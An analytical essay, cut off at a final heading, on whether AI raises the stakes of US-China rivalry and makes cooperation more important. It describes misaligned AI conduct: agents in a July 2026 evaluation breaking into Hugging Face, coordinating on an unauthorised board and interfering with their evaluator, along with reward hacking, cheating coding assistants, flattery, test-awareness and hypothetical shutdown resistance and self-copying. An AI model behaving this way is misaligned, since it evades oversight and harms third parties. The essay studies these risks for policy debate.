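# Does AI raise the stakes of great-power rivalry while US foreign policy is in flux?

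## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They are also the main parties to today's great-power rivalry, the long-running competition for security and influence between the strongest states. US foreign policy, meanwhile, has been changing course since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Some writers on international security put these facts together and conclude that cooperation between the rivals, and shared rules for AI, matter more than they used to. Laid out as an argument, the claim runs:

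1. AI raises what the rivals can win or lose.
2. A changing US foreign policy makes the rivalry harder to manage.
3. Therefore cooperation and norms matter more.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may exist without a treaty or enforcement. For example, several governments have given assurances about whether AI will ever decide to launch nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a norm.

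Each step of the argument could be wrong even if the others are right. The stakes might stay ordinary if AI spreads slowly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, favour cooperation but concede that if AI diffused through economies as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. The change in US policy might turn out to matter little, or might even ease the rivalry. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A reader can also accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because high stakes in an unruly rivalry are also a reason to try to win it or to prepare for the worst.

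### What there is to win or lose

Most of the argument about stakes concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and there is no general agreement that anyone has built either. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, defines it as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance, while Rendall and colleagues define it as one that matches the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for AI in general, so an official who talks of leading in SI may mean only today's chatbots and data centres.

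The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI already helps engineers build new AI systems, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Whether it will happen is disputed, but much of the strategic worry is that one state could be a few months ahead if it does.

A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by reaching an advanced AI capability before its rival. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. In their model the second state also gains, since it can adopt the technology later. A decisive advantage is a much larger lead, enough to let one state impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think it would require a leap in military capability that was too sudden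 for rivals to match and that undermined their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, put the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where winning brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes all, and people who agree that AI is important can still disagree widely about where the advantage falls on it.

Loss of control, by contrast, is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The system need not be hostile. Rendall and colleagues worry most about side effects, such as a system consuming resources people need while it pursues some goal of its own. A related but milder incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that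 tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The incident counts as mild because OpenAI was able to contain the agents.

Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost, meaning that it threatens both the developer and the rival, and they allow it to exceed any gain from a safe victory. So "AI raises the stakes" covers both a bigger prize, which gives each government a reason to want to be first, and a bigger shared danger, which gives both a reason to slow down.

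### How fast AI has advanced, and who is ahead

METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. On a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the best AI score rose from about 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, but the document includes no outside check of that figure. These results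 don't establish when AGI will arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates have since fallen quickly and that many now expect AGI within a decade.

US companies lead on almost all assessments of general capability, as Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, observed, and an essay in Foreign Affairs credits them with roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power against about ten percent for Chinese companies. But "the AI race" can mean several contests, and the same country need not lead in all of them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five:

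- **Innovation.** This is the sprint to AGI. Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead, with the top Chinese models only months behind.
- **Military and intelligence use.** A model is of little use to an army that cannot buy it quickly or fit it into its operations. Kahl and Mitre think China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage here.
- **Adoption across the economy.** US companies excel in software, while China leads the world in installing industrial robots.
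- **The global "tech stack".** The prize is to supply the chips, data centres, data and technical standards on which other countries run their AI. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, measured victory by market share: 80 percent of the world on American technology would be winning.
- **The race to the bottom.** Haste tempts both sides to cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want both governments to avoid this one, and propose narrow cooperation with China for the purpose.

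Speakers switch between meanings of "the AI race" without saying so. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that Sacks justified exporting advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the need to win the AI race. That makes good sense if the race is to supply the world with American technology, but sending scarce chips abroad needs much more argument if the race is to reach AGI.

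### Two kinds of foreign-policy transition

A foreign-policy transition can mean a change of administration or a lasting change in what a country seeks abroad and which commitments it keeps. One often happens without the other, as when a new president continues his predecessor's policy, or when a country drifts into new aims over decades under presidents of both parties.

Both senses apply to the United States after January 2025. The administration changed, and Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of Trump's first acts was to rescind Joe Biden's order imposing basic safety reporting on AI companies. The country's declared aims also shifted, toward global AI "dominance" and the export of American technology. Whether those aims will outlast Trump is unknown, so calling the shift "lasting" is a judgement that could prove wrong. Officials in Beijing have to plan both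 for the new aims continuing and for a reversal in 2029.

This is a case of the commitment problem, a state's inability to make a believable promise about what it will do after its power or government changes. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that however attached leaders are to the status quo, they cannot bind their successors to it.

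### The security dilemma and two games

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size threatened every country with a coast or seaborne trade, whatever the British intended. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI adds a difficulty. Analysts can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way to measure AI, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is stronger.

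Whether rivals can escape the dilemma depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. Two tables show the difference, using illustrative numbers. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China.

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint:

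| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has the following structure, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

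In a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race. Jervis calls it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. The payoffs below are Katzke and Futerman's, rearranged to put the US payoff first:

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
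| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change from the earlier table is the reward for racing alone, which has dropped from 12 to 2. The US government now does better by holding back if it is sure China will hold back (10 against 2), and by racing if it is sure China will race (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the expected payoff to the United States is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

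Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits the real contest. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of a race to superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, whereas Abraham and colleagues argue that the prospects for cooperation depend on whether the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived risks. Governments can also overlook the best outcome in the table. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, in which W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built. He favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

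### Importance and feasibility

The importance of cooperation is how much worse off the parties would be without it. This is separate from its feasibility, which is whether governments could reach an agreement and keep it. Roussel and colleagues make this distinction when discussing a moratorium on superintelligence. They cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Most critics argue that a moratorium is unworkable because each state would have an incentive to defect, and do not dispute the preference expressed in the poll.

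Feasibility depends largely on verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman contrast it with a commitment device, which changes the payoffs so that a state would lose by racing. They think no realistic promise can do that when a state's survival is at stake. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see whether the other is racing. That is enough in a trust dilemma but may well not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

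Unpredictable US foreign policy can make cooperation more important but less feasible. Misreadings become more likely, so a rule or hotline that prevents them is more valuable. But Chinese officials also have less reason to believe that an agreement signed by one American president will bind the next, and in the trust dilemma, losing some of that confidence can move them from restraint to racing. If an agreement becomes twice as valuable but half as likely to hold, the case for spending diplomatic effort on it is roughly unchanged. Someone can therefore accept that cooperation matters more and still recommend putting the effort elsewhere.

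### Four positions

Hardly anyone in this debate expects the rivalry to fade by itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the expectation that the AGI race will intensify amid wider competition between the United States and China. People fall into roughly four camps on what to do about it.

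Advocates of cooperation, including Katzke and Futerman, and Rendall and colleagues, argue that a race endangers both countries and that the two governments share an interest in averting it. Advocates of competition see American leadership as the safeguard. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, takes this view with little qualification. Advocates of deterrence and preparation want the United States to be able to withstand and counter whatever AI brings. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make avoiding disaster along the way their priority, and aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. Others doubt that the stakes are so high, or that there is a race at all. Wang, a writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, takes AI seriously but rejects the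 idea of a decisive advantage and sees no finish line for either country.

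## The case that cooperation matters more now

Rendall and colleagues argue for cooperation by examining what the United States would risk if it tried to reach superintelligence first. It could lose, since at most one country can win such a race and nothing guarantees that the winner will be the country that started it. It could also provoke a war, because a government that expects its rival to gain a lead it can't counter has a reason to act before that happens. Arms races have always carried these two dangers, but a race to superintelligence adds a new one. The winner might be unable to control what it had built, in which case winning would not protect it.

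Katzke and Futerman point out that much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act on its own, whereas nuclear weapons do nothing until somebody decides to use them. A government could therefore beat its rival and still end up at the mercy of its own system. International relations scholars call world politics anarchic because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with a decisive advantage might become that authority, but add that an uncontrolled superintelligence might instead. China would be no safer from an uncontrolled American system than the United States would be, so each government has a stake in how carefully the other develops AI.

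The underlying difficulty is the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train today's models partly by rewarding them for good results, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even when a model behaves well throughout training, its developers learn very little about why. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, and a model with the wrong goal might act quite differently once people start using it. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced models can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

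A faulty goal is dangerous in a superintelligent system because the system might gather power and resist shutdown to pursue it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and few can be reached by a system that has been switched off. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people could simply switch such a system off, since it could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators not to.

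Rendall and colleagues do not claim that this will happen. In the 2023 expert survey, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their argument holds even if the probability is modest, because the possible loss is so large. This is also a weakness, because people can attach a small probability to almost any disaster. Independent evidence that AI systems slip out of their developers' control makes the case much stronger, and some emerged in 2026.

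### How racing makes an accident more likely

Building AGI is quicker and easier without regard for safety, so a government in a hurry is always tempted to neglect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the triple-risk argument a year later, examined the consequences in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They count a state as racing when the main purpose of its frontier AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else, so a country that invests heavily in AI for ordinary economic reasons is not racing.

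The most obvious problem with a race is that it leaves less time for safety research. Supporters of racing make the good point that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing the models down would slow the safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that racing gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, a generation that would have lasted twelve months lasts six. Researchers still get to study every generation, but they reach each new level of capability having done about half the work. If more capable systems are also more dangerous, getting them sooner is not worth the lost safety work.

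Racing would also waste much of the existing safety research, because a good deal of it is tests that warn when a model is becoming too dangerous to build or release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. A developer's *safety range* is the most capable system it can handle safely, and its *capability frontier* is the most capable system it has built so far. The developer is safe as long as its safety range is ahead of its frontier. Tests can show that the frontier is about to overtake the safety range, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop, and in a race it may feel that it can't.

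Competition draws people and computing power away from safety work as well, and it encourages secrecy. American and Chinese researchers who might have worked together on safety would have to keep their results from each other, and the public would know less about what either country was building. This matters because much of the danger has no purely technical fix. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, by which they mean harm on the scale of at least 100 million deaths:

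- a takeover by misaligned AI
- misuse by whoever controls an obedient AI
- a preventive war
- a breakdown of institutions under one disruption after another
- a gradual transfer of power from people to machines, which competition makes hard to refuse

Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the risk of an AI takeover. Addressing the other risks requires laws, treaties and changed habits, which take time no matter how fast the models improve.

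Within a country, a regulator can stop companies from undercutting one another on safety, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that rules would make their country lose ground to its competitors. And if one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone else's caution may not prevent it. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

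Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that companies were already cutting corners on safety and security by 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy that allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing alone would not explain the change, Brundage reasons, because the companies would then have been fixing more of their known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and people reported that coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code, were cheating on programming problems. Researchers at RAND also judged the leading companies to be years away from reliably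 keeping out sophisticated state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

This evidence is about companies, and a government might be more careful. But Brundage expects private companies to keep leading AI development, with growing state support, so their haste would carry over into any systems the state used. His timetable has held up less well than his diagnosis. His prediction that AI would be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete only about half of five-hour tasks.

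Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks slowness could be the greater danger. In her view, the risky period is the ambiguous one before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess at each other's progress, and getting through it quickly could be safer. But her proposal depends on states being able to see what others are doing, so she wants outsiders to be able to track computing power and energy use. If racing makes governments more secretive, they would move quickly without the knowledge of each other's progress that is supposed to make speed safe.

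### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises behind such proposals for the sake of argument and examine what follows. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. A state would have little reason to race if superintelligence were not decisive, or if its rivals did not realise that it mattered.

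If both premises are true, China's leaders would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and would try to copy it or stop it. If their spies could steal the results, the American lead would be worth little. If the project were too secure to steal from, China's leaders would have a stronger motive to attack it.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that could overpower any army could overpower its owner's army too. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which would leave developers very little time to work out how to control each new system. Methods that worked on the last system may fail on a far more capable one.

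Even if the United States avoided war and built a system that obeyed orders, a small group, perhaps the managers of one company or part of the security establishment, would command a force that no other American institution could resist. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably destroy the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend. That part of their argument matters less to Beijing, since China is not a liberal democracy, although Xi Jinping might also worry about a few engineers and officers holding that much power.

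The argument works only against people who accept its premises. It gives people who expect AI to spread gradually no reason to stop competing. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from the effort to keep a general technological edge over China, which was the dominant aim in Washington when they wrote. They are arguing against people who say that superintelligence would be so powerful that America must have it first. Those people have to explain why a system able to defeat the Chinese armed forces would reliably obey the Pentagon.

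Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find this plan optimistic. China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more damage than Americans could bear. Washington would also have to want a safety regime. The change in US policy matters here because, in their judgement, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Katzke and Futerman add that China is less likely to attack if it thinks it may still win the race, but if the race were that close, the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

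### The Hugging Face break-in

There is now evidence of AI agents getting out of hand outside laboratory tests. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. METR's investigators found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

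Rendall and colleagues cite the METR and OpenAI reports on the break-in, along with an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. This supports one step in the argument about alignment, that systems pursue the reward instead of what their developers want. The break-in also showed that a leading developer's barriers could fail and that large numbers of agents could work together without permission. The target was a company outside the evaluation. Agents that can reach another company's servers over the internet could also reach servers in another country, so an accident at an American laboratory might affect China, or one at a Chinese laboratory might affect the United States.

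None of this establishes what a superintelligent system would do. Trying to understand a test is very different from seeking power over people. The break-in may also have resulted from carelessness. The cause matters to the case for cooperation, although Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says it is irrelevant whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from negligence across the industry. If negligence was the cause, American companies and regulators could fix much of the problem without China's help, though Brundage would say that competition makes companies negligent. If even careful developers struggle to control their agents, each country is exposed to the other's mistakes however well it behaves at home.

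### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The break-in helped change the mind of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he took this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had shown what a system could do outside its assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment.

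Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which he admits would be much harder. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but expected research to continue at its usual pace while companies held back releases.

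Amodei's condition for the slowdown is that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from stealing American models or training their own on the output of American ones without permission. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety, and it depends on how big the lead is. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Kahl and Mitre say the best Chinese models are only months behind. If they are right, a pause of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless the restrictions lengthened it or China slowed down as well. Cooperation with Beijing would then make it possible to slow down without losing the lead.

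The restrictions may make that cooperation harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. A commercial interest doesn't make Amodei's reasoning wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone else set the pace. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and set out what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to meet them. The AI commentator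 Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that rivals copy its good practices draws those rivals into racing towards superintelligence.

### Whether a shared danger is enough

Two governments can face the same danger and still not agree to do anything about it. Katzke and Futerman give an example that seems to count against their own position. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that puts its own survival first regards those outcomes as equally bad, so it builds the system because 10 percent is the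 lower risk, even though it knows it is endangering everyone's lives.

Real officials might well think this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Brundage favours cooperation but says common interests are not enough to create norms. Washington and Moscow had good reason to want a nuclear hotline before 1962, but they didn't set one up until the Cuban Missile Crisis prompted them to.

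Advocates of cooperation can reply that the 20 percent in the example is an American guess about what China will do, which inspections or American restraint could lower. Any arrangement that brought it below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if cheating remained possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race and may convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no actor is certain to race.

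The 10 percent figure can change too. If further incidents persuaded American officials that the chance of losing control was 25 percent, they would do better to hold back even without an agreement. But they would have to be persuaded before a catastrophe, and Chinese officials might reach a different figure from the same incidents.

Brundage, in his Perry World House chapter, suggests where cooperation could start. Neither government wants the other to lose control of its AI, and both want to keep the most capable models away from thieves and terrorists. He thinks they could agree on standards for human oversight, security at the leading laboratories, and keeping weapons knowledge out of the output of widely available models. Because a government could agree and then cheat, he would add independent audits and make access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

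Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on AI development, at least in the long run, since better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more faith in sharing safety research, which one country can do without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. A country that learned how to align advanced AI would have the same reason to tell its rivals, and those rivals would have a selfish reason to listen. The parallel is imperfect because a method that makes AI do what its operators want may also make it more useful to them, including to their armed forces, whereas a permissive action link doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

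## The case that competition is the better framing

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever built, and that people could lose control of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he concludes that the United States must build it first, and by a comfortable margin. He shares many of the premises behind the case for cooperation, including the fear of a tight race, but he doesn't believe an early agreement with China would hold. Other advocates of competition are less interested in superintelligence and mainly want American companies to supply the world with AI. These arguments need separate treatment because an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

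### Who would set the rules

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, police officers can look away and generals can stage coups. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would end this dependence. A leader could program robot soldiers and police to obey nobody else, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. If the Chinese Communist Party got these tools first, it could make its rule permanent and perhaps impose its will on other countries.

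Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he doesn't assume they are America's. He wants a world in which people can keep finding and correcting their mistakes, which gives even people who dislike American policy a reason to prefer an American lead. But the argument also depends on what Chinese leaders would do with superintelligence. He admits he doesn't know their intentions and relies on their record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

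Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. It argues that governments that host the leading developers will shape the rules for AI, and that China's government already uses AI to censor speech and to monitor people in Xinjiang through facial recognition and biometric data. Better AI would make this cheaper, and Chinese exports would help other autocrats do the same. This version is easier to believe because it claims less. It supports staying ahead of China and selling AI to countries that would otherwise buy Chinese systems, but not a rush to superintelligence.

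Bill Drexel, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, looks beyond military and economic power. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) examines four areas where AI raises moral questions for everyone, and rates both the two countries' influence and their prospects of working together:

| Area | What is at stake | US and Chinese influence | Prospects for cooperation |
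|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | How much machines may decide in war, and who answers for their mistakes | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship and policing, and the openness of government | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, reproductive selection and military biotechnology | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in nuclear, biological and cyber systems, and loss of control | Medium | Medium-low |

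CNAS accepts that all four areas call for cooperation, but thinks China's diplomacy makes it unlikely. It expects that if the two countries were evenly matched and couldn't agree, each would lower its standards to keep up with the other, so it wants the United States to get as far ahead as possible.

A large lead would make it easier for the United States to keep its own standards high, but China would be further behind and so have more reason to cut corners. This matters more for catastrophic risks, where a mistake in one country can harm the rest, than for surveillance, where the main contest is over which country's approach others copy. CNAS considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and suggests that spreading American AI may do more good than limited safety agreements. Spreading it would make other countries less dependent on Chinese systems, but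 would do nothing about the systems that Chinese companies build for use in China.

### Using a lead to buy time

One argument for competition is that a wide lead gives a country time to make AI safe. Suppose the leading country needs six months to make sure that a new system is safe before letting it help build the next one, and its rival keeps working at the same pace. A two-year lead would shrink to eighteen months, while a two-month lead would become a four-month deficit. Aschenbrenner uses the contrast between two years and two months to argue that a narrow lead leaves no margin for safety. With a wide lead, a country could "cash in" part of it by delaying, or by moving much of its computing power from building more capable models to alignment research.

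In its paper, Anthropic agrees with Brundage that competition makes companies careless. He would address this with agreed standards, whereas Anthropic would first put the democracies 12 to 24 months ahead.

Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful". A government that understood the dangers of superintelligence would also understand the danger of coming second, so it would be tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons. A government that secretly built more would still have faced retaliation. But if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a government that cheated could win before anyone had time to respond.

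He would therefore wait to negotiate until the United States was clearly going to win. It would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

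Amodei once held a similar view. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

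By September 2026, Amodei wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that his three steps need not happen strictly in order, so the West wouldn't have to defeat China's AI industry before talking to Beijing. He still wanted an American lead and strict controls on chips. The main change was in what he thought the lead was for. In 2024 it was supposed to make autocracies give up the contest, and in 2026 it was also supposed to let American companies slow down.

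### When only one side holds back

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies carry on, the most capable systems will eventually come from developers outside the reach of American law, and American caution will have done nothing to make those systems safer. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump for this sort of reason in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei takes the problem seriously too. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War tactic*).

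Restraint is riskier if the rival is also less careful. According to Anthropic, only three of China's 13 top AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies have also often published their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), which lets anyone who has them remove the safeguards.

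This is good evidence that those Chinese models were easier to misuse. It's much weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of an AI system, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises.

The argument applies only to a slowdown that China doesn't match and that uses up the American lead. Stronger proposals often avoid this problem by including China. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that he wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI. Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race, rejects much of Amodei's reasoning about China in *The Race to What?* but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

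Negotiations could also help the country that is behind. If the leader slows down during talks, its rival gains ground even if the talks fail. Joint research might teach the rival methods it would otherwise have had to discover or steal. If the talks succeed, the rival might sign an agreement and then cheat. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that any agreement with authoritarian governments must address secret non-compliance.

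People who distrust such talks can point to what Chinese companies have done to keep up. Anthropic accuses them of smuggling chips and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on the output of American ones. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies will evade rules that Washington imposes on them. That's a good reason to insist on inspections, although it doesn't show how Beijing would treat an agreement it had chosen to sign.

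The danger also depends on the subject of the talks. Governments can discuss how to warn each other about an accident without slowing their companies or revealing how to build a better model. Joint research on alignment is riskier in that respect.

### How the competitive view became policy

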